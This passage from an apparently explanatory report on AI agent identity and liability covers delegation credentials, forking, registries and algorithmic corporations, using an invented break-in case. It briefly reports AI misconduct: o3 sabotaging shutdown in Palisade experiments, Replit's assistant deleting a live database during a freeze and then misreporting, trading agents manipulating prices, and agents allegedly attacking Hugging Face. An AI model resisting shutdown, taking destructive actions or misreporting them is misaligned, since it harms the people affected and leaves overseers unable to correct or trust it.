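Suppose the German wholesaler signs a credential that lets its first Frankfurt copy spend 60,000 euros on office supplies this month. The copy forks and gives one of its forks a credential to spend up to 1,000 euros on paper today. When the fork orders 800 euros' worth of paper, it sends the shop both credentials and signs the order with its own private key. The shop then works backwards:

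1. It checks the signature on the order against the public key in the fork's credential. This shows that the sender has the fork's key and has not merely picked up its credential somewhere.
2. It checks that the first copy signed the fork's credential.
3. It compares the limits. Paper falls under office supplies, 1,000 euros is less than 60,000, and today is within this month.
4. It finds out whether anyone has revoked either credential.
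5. It checks the wholesaler's signature on the first credential, using a public key that it has good reason to believe is the wholesaler's.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes such a procedure, which checks the credentials from last to first and rejects any step that would widen the permission. It repeats the whole check every time, because a credential that was valid a minute ago may not be valid now. The chain also makes it possible to withdraw permission from part of a group. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) uses the example of a travel agent that delegates to a flight agent and a hotel agent. Each credential can refer to its parent, so cancelling one also cancels everything below it. The wholesaler could use this to stop a misbehaving fork and all its descendants while its other copies kept working.

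Comparing limits is the weakest step in practice. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for following a chain of several agents back to a person. Shops also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions, so a program may not be able to tell whether "stationery" is narrower than "office supplies". A valid chain also does not show that the permission was sensible. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an AI model may choose what to delegate, even if cryptography prevents anyone from expanding it afterwards. The first copy could have allowed the fork to spend 50,000 euros on paper without breaking any rule.

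### Forks, moves and merges

Chan and colleagues would record lineage by giving each branch of a conversation its own ID and a link to the ID of the instance it came from. They imagine a fraudster whose agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that internet addresses might lead police to the same person, though more slowly.

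A lineage record can also control what copies are allowed to do, but a chain of signatures does not stop forks from multiplying a spending limit. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If both inherit the permission, they can spend 200 units together while each stays within its own limit. For the wholesaler, sixty copies with the same 60,000-euro credential could spend 3.6 million euros. A shop that checks one fork's chain would find nothing wrong, because it cannot see what the other forks have bought elsewhere.

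Zhu and Wang divide the parent's permission among its forks instead of copying it. A central ledger records what the parent has left, shares it among the forks, and deactivates the parent in the same step, so the parent and forks can never spend the same money. This is stricter than the rule in *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents in which a fork inherits the conversation and a permission "no wider than" its source's. That rule alone would allow the overspending. But Zhu and Wang's guarantee holds only if every purchase or other protected action goes through the ledger. They tested their method on 32 preset decisions, and it got all of them right, but they did not test it in a marketplace of competing companies.

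The proposals differ on whether an instance restored from an old saved state should keep its ID. Chan and colleagues would tentatively let it, so that people can still find its earlier incidents. Zhu and Wang require a new identity, because otherwise an operator could reload an agent to recover a budget it had already spent or a permission somebody had revoked. A new ID linked to the old one would meet both concerns, and Chan and colleagues mention it as an alternative.

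It makes sense for an agent to keep its identifier when it moves to another server, provided the original stops. *SoulAuth* (2026) describes a system that records one identity before and after such a move, without establishing whether the agent still has "the same mind". If the original keeps running, both copies have the same memories and will give the same answer when asked who they are. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) concludes that, however similar the copies are, only the authorised successor may continue as the original, and that copying an agent's memory does not copy its authority. An operator who wants to run several copies at once needs an explicit policy on which copy is responsible for what.

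Merges are the hardest case. Chan and colleagues would give a merged instance a new ID with links to all its parents, which may keep running. In *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), an agent with several parents gets new keys and does not inherit their credentials or permissions by default. Zhu and Wang leave merged authority out of their system. One reason for caution is that a merged agent could combine permissions that nobody approved together, such as reading customer files and sending email. If a Frankfurt copy and a Singapore copy merged, the record would show ancestors from two companies. Whoever started the merged copy and signed its new credential would be the natural operator, but a court might have to consider whether the fault came from the other company's ancestor.

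All of this depends on an accurate record of each copy's ancestry. A copy could falsely claim a respectable parent, which is presumably why *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) has the parent co-sign each link. The three other systems in its comparison lack this feature. Hiding a real parent is easier. Chan and colleagues note that a user can paste an old conversation into a new session by hand, leaving the new instance with no recorded ancestor. The company running the system could look for similar conversations, but only by inspecting what its customers write.

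### Know-your-agent checks in shops and payments

Banks have to establish who their customers are before opening an account. A know-your-agent check applies the same idea to software. Before accepting an agent's order, a business finds out which agent it is, who operates it and what it may do. Otsuka and colleagues mention two such products, from Vouched and HUMAN Security. Payment companies are also interested, because a merchant needs to know whether a cardholder authorised a program to buy something. Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes for purchases by AI agents in 2025, and the start-up Skyfire published a protocol that puts an agent's identity and its payment into signed tokens.

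Payments are a promising place to start, because the money has to come from somebody's account and a bank has usually checked who owns it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) would let whoever is dealing with the agent decide how much to check. A shop might ignore identity for a small order, confirm that the agent is registered for a larger one, and ask for proof of authority before a large transfer. They think this could begin with existing standards and no new legislation. They also warn that strict limits on access to payment systems could push agents towards less regulated ones. They see cryptocurrency as a particular risk because it has no identity layer.

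An identity check depends on the accuracy of the information behind it. Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents from different companies find each other, uses an "agent card" that describes an agent's skills and how to authenticate it. The publisher writes the card. A signature can show who published it, but Otsuka and colleagues note that no independent body confirms the card's contents. Commercial identity products also use incompatible formats, so a credential that one shop accepts may not work at another. The main limitation for the Australian supplier is that a know-your-agent check protects a business only when an agent asks to deal with it, and an agent that breaks in does not go through the check.

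### How many agents identify themselves

Few widely used AI agents were documented as identifying themselves at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 such agents and gave the companies four weeks to correct the findings. For 21 of the 30, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven had published the stable names and internet addresses that a website needs to recognise them, and six used names that made them look like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. The index did not test how the agents behaved, so some may have identified themselves even though this was not documented.

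Even the signature from ChatGPT Agent shows only that a request came from that product. A website cannot use the signature alone to tell one user's copy from another's. OpenAI may be able to tell them apart from its own records, but a victim would need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order to get that information.

Company practice is not much better. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys. Others let agents use human staff's credentials. If the contractor's ten Singapore copies shared one key, the contractor's records might show that the key was used to access the supplier's system, but not which copy used it.

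Agents that identify themselves honestly also lose access to some websites. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 10,000 popular websites, once as an ordinary browser and once under the name that ChatGPT uses when it fetches a page for a user. The requests were otherwise identical. The agent got the same page as the browser on 74 per cent of sites, a different page on 5 per cent and a refusal on 21 per cent. Only 5.7 per cent of sites refused an unknown bot. An operator therefore has a good reason to make its agent look like a person or an obscure program.

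But Chen and colleagues also sent requests through a genuine Claude service, which websites could verify because it connects from addresses that Anthropic publishes. It received 77 per cent of the pages that had refused their imitation with the same name. This is good evidence that verified agents get better access, and so that operators may adopt identifiers without a legal requirement. It is weaker evidence that they would adopt one for each copy, because the websites were recognising the company that ran the service. That may be enough for website owners until a single copy causes trouble and they want to block it alone.

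### Surveillance and pseudonyms

A permanent identifier for every agent would be a powerful tool for tracking people. If a household uses one assistant to book doctors, buy train tickets and read the news, a record of the assistant's activity would show the household's medical appointments, travel and reading. Chan and colleagues compare the danger to that of cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people across websites. They also fear that companies would rank users by their agents' histories, that thieves would steal the databases linking identifiers to accounts, and that governments would force companies to hand over those databases. Lineage records increase the privacy risk because outsiders can use the links between copies to connect activities that the user had kept separate.

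The main response is to use pseudonyms. Hadfield and colleagues describe a system, designed at a workshop in August 2026, in which an agent registers with a third party that knows who is responsible for it. The agent then shows others only a pseudonymous identifier. The group compares this identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the owner. A neutral third party would hold sensitive information and disclose it only under due process of law, after an agent had caused harm. The identifiers are also "pairwise", which in identity systems normally means that each business sees a different identifier for the same holder, so businesses cannot use the identifiers to link their records of that holder.

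*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) recommends a type of credential that lets the holder reveal only the facts a transaction requires. A wine merchant could learn that an agent's user is over eighteen without learning the user's name or date of birth.

Pseudonyms work well against advertisers and curious shopkeepers but less well against governments, because somebody still has the list that connects pseudonyms to people, and "due process" protects users only where courts are independent. Some critics would therefore require identifiers only for the agents of businesses and public bodies, not for personal assistants. That exemption would not affect the invented case, because all three operators are companies. Fraudsters could exploit it by claiming that their agents were personal assistants, though a bank or telephone company could still ask for identification before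 a risky transaction.

### Copies that exist for milliseconds

Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. Whether the checks are fast enough depends on the design. In tests of 1,200 requests, *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) found that each extra step in a delegation chain added about 14 milliseconds, and that a three-step chain took just under 80 milliseconds. A very short-lived copy could therefore stop running before a shop had finished checking it. *AIP* (2026) reported much shorter delays for a rival protocol, which added 0.22 milliseconds to a simple connection between an agent and a tool, and 2.35 milliseconds to a task involving several agents, or 0.086 per cent of that task's total time.

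Both results come from the designers' own prototypes, and neither includes the cost of running a registry for billions of copies. Still, the time spent checking signatures is a poor reason to reject identifiers. Keeping the records is likely to cost more, since a victim may complain months after a copy is gone. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests credentials that expire after five minutes. Businesses would then have less need to check whether a credential has been cancelled, but longer-lived agents would have to keep renewing theirs.

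Operators can also avoid registering copies that never deal with outsiders. If a Frankfurt copy starts twenty helpers to compare prices and then places the order itself, the shop needs only the ordering copy's identity. The wholesaler can record the helpers internally. This rule would cut the number of public identifiers considerably, but it fails if a helper reaches the internet without permission, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

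### Operators who stay outside the system or cannot pay

Criminals will not register their agents, and an agent that has escaped its operator probably will not register either. The only available response is to make it inconvenient to operate without an identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could cap requests and restrict any visitor that fails a test designed to detect software. They also point out that honest people who run their own models would be locked out unless they had a free and simple way to get identifiers. Some operators would obtain an identifier and lend it to others.

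One way to include people who run their own agents is to do without a central issuer. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue that no single registrar can serve agents that fork at machine speed across platforms that do not trust each other. They prefer identifiers that an agent generates from its own public key, so that it can prove an identifier is its own without asking anyone. Such identifiers are quick and easy to create, but this also helps attackers, who the paper assumes can register valid identifiers and fork models at negligible cost. Because a thousand identifiers could belong to one fraudster rather than a thousand customers, the scheme also requires a signed link from the agent to a responsible human.

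Even a verified link may lead to an owner who can't pay. Hood's draft accepts a registered organisation as an owner, even if it has no money. The supplier would then know which copy broke in and who ran it, but would still be 100,000 euros short. Ramil and colleagues propose tying collateral to an agent's actions in advance, and legislators could make insurance a condition of registration. Both proposals need an identifier, because an insurer has to know which agents it covers, but the victim's protection comes from the collateral or the policy.

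### The break-in with identifiers in place

Suppose the supplier admits only identified agents to its stock system, and the intruder logged in with a valid credential before entering areas it had no permission to enter. The log now contains an identifier, so the supplier asks the registry who is behind it, with a court order if necessary, and learns that it belongs to the seventh of the contractor's ten copies. The deletion of that copy matters much less than before, because the identifier is still in the supplier's log and the registry. The wholesaler and the Brazilian partner are no longer the obvious suspects, and the supplier can claim against the contractor on the same legal grounds as any victim who knows the operator's name.

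For that claim, an identifier for the contractor would have been almost as useful as one for the copy, but identifying the copy helps with other questions. The delegation chain shows what the contractor allowed the seventh copy to do, which helps a court decide whether the break-in fell within its task. If the other nine copies had the same permissions and behaved normally, an outsider may have hijacked this one. The contractor can check whether the copy had descendants and cancel their credentials too. It can also keep the other nine in service, which is the strongest self-interested reason for operators to want an identifier for each copy.

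If the copies' shared saved state contained a credential and its private key, and nobody replaced them, a hundred copies could present the same identity, and the registry would lead to whoever registered it first. That might well be the wholesaler, even though the contractor's copy broke in. The operators therefore need to give every copy a new key and credential before it does anything else, and remove the old ones.

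Now suppose the intruder got in through a flaw in the supplier's software and never presented a credential. The other copies' identifiers could help the supplier eliminate suspects, but only if the operators' logs record what each copy was doing at the time. Otherwise, even a perfectly run registry would give the supplier only a list of a hundred copies that might have done it.

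## The view that a group of copies should be one legal entity

Arbel and colleagues would put all the copies that work together into one company with its own money, which they call an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI agents would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. If any of the copies did damage, the victim would sue the company, so the supplier would not need to know which of the hundred copies broke in. Ordinary employers are already in much the same position. In *Cassidy*, a hospital had to pay although nobody could name the careless employee.

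### Karnow's registry and the "electronic persons" of 2017

The US lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed an early version of this idea in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996). Developers would submit an intelligent program to a "Turing Registry" for certification and pay a premium, which would rise with the program's intelligence because Karnow expected more intelligent programs to be riskier. If a certified program was involved in an accident, the registry would compensate the victim without working out whose fault it was. Karnow thought the system would be self-enforcing because network operators would refuse uncertified programs.

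Like Karnow, Arbel and colleagues want a registry and want businesses to refuse unregistered agents. The main difference is that Karnow's registry would pay victims from a common fund, while an A-corp would pay from its own assets, which could run out. The common fund protects victims well but gives a particular program nothing to lose.

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution, which was not binding, also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. In 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the proposed status, partly because they feared that manufacturers would use it to escape liability. In 2020, the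 Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

The 2017 proposal also fits software badly. People can count and number robots because each has one body. If an agent with the status of an electronic person forked into a hundred copies, a court could not tell from the resolution whether there was one electronic person or a hundred.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues separate two kinds of AI identity that other writers often treat as one. "Thin" identity connects each act of an AI to a human who might be liable for it, much as a bank connects an account to a customer. Most proposals for agent identifiers serve this purpose. "Thick" identity distinguishes AI agents from each other, as lasting units with their own consistent goals, so that the law can penalize the agent that misbehaved.

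They explain the second task with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two people. But if both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything Betty does and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. To deter these twins, the law has to treat them as one person and punish both.

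Forked copies could resemble either pair. Two copies that manage a warehouse may not mind which of them orders the paper. Arbel and colleagues also imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. These might work together or fight over the customer's money, and it is hard to say in advance which they would do. This is a difficulty for penalties aimed at single copies. If the wholesaler's sixty copies all pursue one goal, shutting down the seventh hardly affects that goal. (Whether they are "really" one agent is a question about identity that philosophers dispute, and the A-corp is meant to work without an answer.)

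### Why they think liability for humans is too weak

Arbel and colleagues still want humans to be held responsible. They require human owners partly so that a victim can find someone to sue. But owners may be abroad, dead, bankrupt or hard to locate. Even a solvent owner who takes every reasonable precaution cannot foresee everything an agent will do, and checking each step would cost more than the agent saves.

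They ask readers to imagine that a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the legal system can punish only Walmart. The company may have had no way of knowing what the employee planned, but the employee knew and could have prevented the killings simply by not committing them. They think AI agents are in a similar position, because an agent's goals come from its training, instructions and memories, and nobody controls or even sees all of these. One of their examples is a group of stock-trading agents that learned, without being asked, to inflate a share price and then sell. Another is Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, then falsely reported that the data could not be recovered.

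Desai and Riedl's objection that software does not fear being sued or losing pay applies to this proposal too. Arbel and colleagues reply that fear is unnecessary. An agent that changes its plan when a tool fails or becomes expensive can also change it when breaking the law becomes expensive. However, the agent must have something to lose. At present it has nothing, and the A-corp is designed to change that.

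The comparison with Walmart is weaker because Walmart cannot modify its employees the way a company can modify its AI agent. After the database incident, Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company announced changes to keep test databases separate from live ones. Pressure on the company changed what its agent could do without anyone having to punish the agent. The argument for treating copies as one legal entity is more persuasive when an operator, like the wholesaler, licenses its agent and cannot retrain the model, or when agents run for months without anyone reading their logs.

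### How an algorithmic corporation works

Human owners create an A-corp by registering it and disclosing who they are. A later sale takes effect only once it is publicly recorded. The registry gives the company a unique number and stores its public keys. The owners then give the master private key to an AI manager, and any agent that holds this key can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.

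The manager gives other copies tokens with narrower powers. In the household story, one copy might have a token that lets it view the network settings but not change them, and another might be able to spend up to 100 dollars. A model from a different developer could receive read-only access. Businesses verify these tokens in much the same way as a delegation chain, and do not need to know whether they are dealing with the same copy as yesterday.

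The registry could also publish each agent's limits, such as what it may buy, how much it may spend and when its powers end. A purchase outside these limits would fail. Arbel and colleagues estimate that a check would take 100 to 300 milliseconds. The shop would see the company's number but usually not its owner's name, though investigators could obtain the name if they needed it.

Anything an agent does under the company's credentials would count as the company's act. An ordinary employer can argue that an employee was acting outside the job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would not recognise the agent as a separate party to blame. A claimant would therefore avoid most of the disputes over scope of employment that arise when suing an operator.

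Arbel and colleagues also state the opposite rule, that without the certificate the A-corp has in law "done nothing". This makes sense for contracts and payments, where the other side can insist on seeing a credential, but not for break-ins, where the intruder doesn't present one. If courts applied the rule literally, a copy could avoid making its company liable by breaking in anonymously. For wrongs of this kind, courts would therefore have to accept other evidence, such as records of which company paid for the computing.

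The owners would normally have limited liability, so they could lose what they had put into the company but not their other property. But courts can disregard the company and make its owners pay ("piercing the veil") if the owners gave it too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the wrongful act would also be personally liable, as would someone who carelessly built a dangerous agent. Arbel and colleagues argue for otherwise protecting owners because protection would encourage people to use A-corps, and because making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented does not deter anyone.

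They still expect voluntary use to fall short, and think the law should eventually require any AI that takes significant actions in public to act through a registered A-corp. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its registration beforehand. Some agents will lie about who they belong to, and some customers, such as money launderers, prefer not to know. Other businesses will skip the check because it costs money and might lose them a sale. The proposed law would require agents to show credentials and businesses to verify them. A business that failed to verify them might share liability for the harm. A milder version would cover only risky fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

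### How shared assets are supposed to produce a single purpose

A hundred copies put into one company will not automatically act as one, but Arbel and colleagues argue that they will come to do so because they depend on the same money. Three of the argument's six steps are predictions without data.

1. Every agent needs resources to reach its goals. Above all it needs computing power, without which it cannot run. Few people would dispute this.
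2. Agents can legally hold resources only through an A-corp. This would be a rule of the new system, and it would work only if the companies that sell computing power refused to deal with agents outside it.
3. The agent with the master key risks everything if it shares its powers with a copy that has different goals. That copy could spend the money or commit a wrong for which the company has to pay, and the first agent would have no legal claim against it. This follows from the rules.
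4. The agent with the key will therefore give wide powers only to agents that share its goals, and will restrict and audit the rest. This is a prediction.
5. Some managers will choose badly. Their companies will run out of money and stop, so that the surviving companies are those whose agents work towards the same ends. This is also a prediction, based on how markets treat human firms.
6. The surviving companies will obey the law when breaking it would cost them more than it brings in. This prediction relies on the previous two.

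The fourth step assumes that an agent can tell what its own goals are and which other agents share them. Arbel and colleagues cite early research suggesting that language models can report some of their internal processes. They have also built a website where visitors can change the legal penalties in a scenario and watch how models respond. If a model responds to a penalty in a simulation, that is some evidence that agents react to incentives, but it does not show that a group of copies would guard a shared budget for months.

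Experiments by Palisade Research (2025) offer a little evidence on whether models treat their copies as themselves. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of the first 100 runs. Models that had already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models care about what happens to their copies. If so, a manager might trust a copy with the master key more readily than it would trust another developer's model. But a copy may want to be the one that reaches the goal, and would then compete with the other copies for the company's money. Arbel and colleagues expect a manager that wants this to keep the key away from its copies.

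The fifth step has a different weakness, because bankruptcy removes companies that lose money, which are not always the ones that do harm. An A-corp that steals price lists and never gets caught will grow richer, so the sixth step works only if victims can trace wrongs to the right company. Victims who cannot are in the same position as the Australian supplier. Whenever an A-corp fails because one of its copies did something disastrous, that copy's victims are among the company's unpaid creditors.

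Agents can also coordinate without a common budget. The OpenAI agents in California's complaint allegedly worked together without owning a company. A group like that might include agents from several A-corps, and the law would then divide the group in a way that had little to do with which agents had worked together.

### Registering copies without making them a person

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that does not rely on an AI-run company. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registered agent is a "legal object", closer to a registered ship than to a corporation, and it must be linked to a named person or company. They see little point in making the agent a legal person, because it has no body for a court to imprison and no feelings for a punishment to affect. That person or company signs a machine-readable mandate that sets out what the agent may do. Before each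 significant act, a program called the legal interlock checks the act against the mandate and allows it, refuses it or refers it to the signatory.

Blycha and colleagues call an agent that another agent creates a "replicant", whether it is an exact copy or a helper with a different job. AULA requires a replicant to be registered as a child of its creator before it acts, and its powers cannot exceed its creator's. The operator decides beforehand whether an agent may copy itself, for what purpose, how many copies and generations it may create, and which models and servers the copies may run on.

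An agent and its copies form a "collection", with a second mandate for the group. The group mandate can cap the total spending of the wholesaler's sixty copies, so that copying does not multiply a spending limit. It also caps how many requests for approval the group may send to the responsible person. If the copies exceed that number, the system can narrow their powers or stop further copying until the person has caught up. An agent may not approve requests from copies it has made.

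Like an A-corp, a collection is a group of copies under one name, but it owns nothing. The wholesaler would still be directly exposed to claims over its sixty copies, with no separate company in between. AULA also groups agents by who created them and on whose authority, so the wholesaler's and the contractor's agents stay in separate collections even if they work together every day, whereas they could jointly run one A-corp.

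Blycha and colleagues argue that a recorded mandate would make it harder for an operator to say it never imagined its agent would act as it did. They limit this point to disputes between the operator and those it dealt with, and leave open how a mandate affects claims by strangers. Under their proposal, the ordinary law of negligence and vicarious liability still governs harm to a stranger who has no contract with any participant. AULA would therefore help the supplier mainly by providing better evidence. It might also have stopped the break-in, if the copy's attempt went through the interlock.

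AULA has no performance data yet. Blycha and colleagues say it can prevent some failures "by construction", but they describe this as a design claim that still needs formal proof. Simulations at a supercomputing centre are comparing agents under AULA with agents under existing controls, and the results are not out. Blycha and colleagues expect the benefit to rise with the share of agents that are registered.

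Every agent must have an owner. Nobody can register an agent that acts only for itself, and an agent whose owner disappears loses its authority when its credential expires. Blycha and colleagues say that AULA could attach duties directly to an AI if the law ever recognised one as a person, but they do not argue that the law should do so.

### Companies with too little money and owners out of reach

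If limited liability protects owners, an operator has a reason to create many small A-corps. The wholesaler could put each of its sixty copies into a separate company with 500 euros in the bank, and a victim with a claim for 100,000 euros would collect almost nothing. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage this. They also point out that the telephone company AT&T has not split into millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers, because that would make the business harder to run.

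Smaller businesses have split themselves up when it paid to do so. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued a man who had spread his cabs over ten companies, each of which owned two cabs and carried only the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court held that the facts alleged were not enough to make him pay personally. Arbel and colleagues cite the case among the authorities on piercing the veil, and they want courts to pierce it more readily for A-corps because new ones will be so easy to create. Until courts do, anyone who relies on the doctrine risks the same result as in *Walkovszky*.

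Owners could also empty a company before the victim sues. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and wind the company up. Creditors can sometimes reverse such payments, but only through another lawsuit.

A compulsory bond or insurance policy would be a more dependable safeguard. Blycha and colleagues describe a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach with three levels of registration for agents, the highest of which requires a bond. Banks and trading partners may also refuse to deal with an A-corp with little money, but this does not help someone an A-corp burgles.

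Even a properly funded A-corp can leave a victim worse off than a rule that makes deployers liable for their copies. If the wholesaler is vicariously liable, its warehouses, stock and bank accounts can all be used to pay the supplier. If the copies belong to an A-corp, the supplier can normally claim only what that company owns. Arbel and colleagues reply that punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm achieves nothing. This is a reasonable point about deterrence, but the supplier has still lost 100,000 euros, and the owner chose to use the agents and stood to profit from them.

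Arbel and colleagues are open to legislators extending the owners' liability or removing the limit on it. That would meet the objection, but owners who gained no protection from an A-corp would have much less reason to set one up, so the system would depend almost entirely on compulsion.

### Wealth in the hands of AI systems

Other critics fear that A-corps would be too successful. If companies run by AI outcompete companies run by people, a growing part of the economy could end up under AI control. An AI might also behave well only until it has enough money to misbehave. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that algorithms should not be allowed to run businesses, because criminals would be the main users of such businesses, which could move to whichever country regulated them least.

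On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to permit "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. President Javier Milei defended the bill in the *Financial Times*, and days later the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political system. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib responded in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They approve of the bill's rule that a company must pay from its assets for harm its agents cause. But the bill requires little more than a declaration in the company's charter and the word "Automatizada" in its name. With no registry, keys or disclosure of owners, victims may be unable to find out which company to sue. They think Harari is right about this, but they believe that AI agents will enter the economy anyway and should do so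 under names and with assets that the law can reach.

Their replies to the wider fear are more speculative. They argue that the profits from automation may well go to a handful of AI developers, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. An AI that can earn money legally has less to gain from going rogue, and other A-corps that profit from orderly trade would have a reason to help stop it. If an A-corp does go wrong, a court can seize its assets. All this assumes that governments act while they are still more powerful than the companies. Human owners provide some protection because they can withdraw the profits or close the company, but they may be slow to do either while it is making them rich.

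### Which copy would be the person

Under the A-corp proposal, none of the copies becomes a legal person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal personhood. The law creates "fictional" persons, such as companies, and can change or dissolve them as policy requires. It recognises "non-fictional" persons, such as human beings, because of what they already are, and cannot simply take away their basic rights. When a country makes a river a legal person, the person is strictly an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river itself remains a thing. An A-corp would relate to its copies in the same way. It would survive the deletion of any of them, and it could replace its AI manager with a different model.

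Which copy is the person matters seriously only for the second, non-fictional kind of personhood. Alexander and colleagues think that treating AI systems as objects was still adequate in 2025. They tentatively suggest that some future systems should be recognised as non-fictional persons if they are sufficiently advanced and sufficiently distinct from each other, but they say it is unresolved which systems or instances would qualify. Forking makes this harder to resolve. If a recognised person split into a hundred copies, either ninety-nine new persons would have appeared in a second or one copy would have rights that its exact duplicates lacked, and deleting a spare copy might count as killing a person.

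Some opponents of A-corps see them as a first step towards rights of this kind. Alexander and colleagues reject that idea because a company cannot legally become a natural person. They also do not favour fictional personhood for the advanced systems they have in mind. They think it would solve some legal contradictions but create others, and that it would not last.

Within an A-corp, a more practical question is which copy manages the company. The law would accept any agent with the master key as the manager. The owners would have to keep this key, like other credentials, out of the saved state that the copies share. Otherwise, two copies could sell the same stock to different buyers.

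### State laws against AI personhood

Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law also denies it to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's H.B. 249, from 2024, forbids public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI.

These laws would clearly prevent an AI from becoming a legal person itself. It is less clear that they would prevent an A-corp, because the legal person would be a company with human owners. A court might accept that distinction, or it might decide that a company run entirely by AI evades the ban. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025, H.B. 469, addressed that possibility by proposing to bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors, officers or managers.

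Ordinary company law can be an obstacle too. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Limited liability companies have more freedom, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that their founding agreements can already give legal effect to an algorithm's decisions. Wyoming and Tennessee go further and let decentralised autonomous organisations, groups that run themselves partly or wholly through software, register as companies. Arbel and colleagues regard those statutes as a precedent for replacing human managers with software, though they reject the anonymity for which such organisations are known.

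### The hundred copies as one company or three

Suppose the German, Brazilian and Singaporean businesses had put all hundred copies into one A-corp, and the supplier can show that the intruder was one of them. The supplier can then sue the A-corp without finding out which copy acted or which business was running it. It can also still be paid even though the copy was deleted, because the money belonged to the A-corp, which still has it.

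How much the supplier recovers depends on what the company owns. If the company has 40,000 euros, the supplier is still 60,000 short unless insurance covers the rest or a court finds that the owners underfunded the company and makes them pay it. If the three businesses own the company in proportion to their copies, the wholesaler loses 24,000 of the 40,000 euros, the Brazilian partner 12,000 and the contractor 4,000, even if the contractor's copy caused the harm. The wholesaler might think this unfair, but it would have had a good reason to insist on tight limits for the contractor's copies from the beginning. So would the AI manager, if Arbel and colleagues are right about how such managers behave.

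But the three businesses in this case are independent, with their own tasks and customers, so they would more naturally form three A-corps (of sixty, thirty and ten copies) than one. Since the intruder left no credential, the supplier would be no better off than with three ordinary operators. It could find the numbers and owners of all three companies in the registry, but not which one to sue.

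## The view that several parties should share the loss when the copy is unknown

Someone claiming compensation normally has to prove who caused the loss, so the Australian supplier gets nothing if it can trace the break-in only to a group of three companies. Supporters of shared liability would let it collect compensation anyway and leave the companies to divide the cost. Courts have allowed such claims against careless hunters, drug manufacturers and employers who exposed their staff to asbestos, but they attached conditions, and those cases all predate AI agents.

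The case for sharing starts from the fact that any rule will sometimes produce the wrong result. Some people who were certainly wronged will get no compensation if courts insist on proof of which copy was responsible, and some companies will pay for things their copies did not do if courts relax that requirement. Lord Bingham, the senior judge in the leading English asbestos case, accepted that a relaxed rule could be unjust to an employer, but thought this "heavily outweighed" by the injustice of denying redress to a sick worker whose employers had all failed to protect him. Lord Phillips recounts this in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011).

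Another argument for sharing the loss is that the operators chose to run copies that nobody can tell apart and decided what records to keep. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and no witness could say how. The Supreme Court of California required the hotel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. An operator that runs sixty agents without a log likewise deprives the victim of evidence.

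### Joint and several liability and acting in concert

Joint and several liability lets the victim claim the whole loss from any one of several liable parties. The supplier could sue the German wholesaler alone and collect 100,000 euros. The wholesaler could then demand contributions from the other two companies, but it would have to collect them in Brazil and Singapore.

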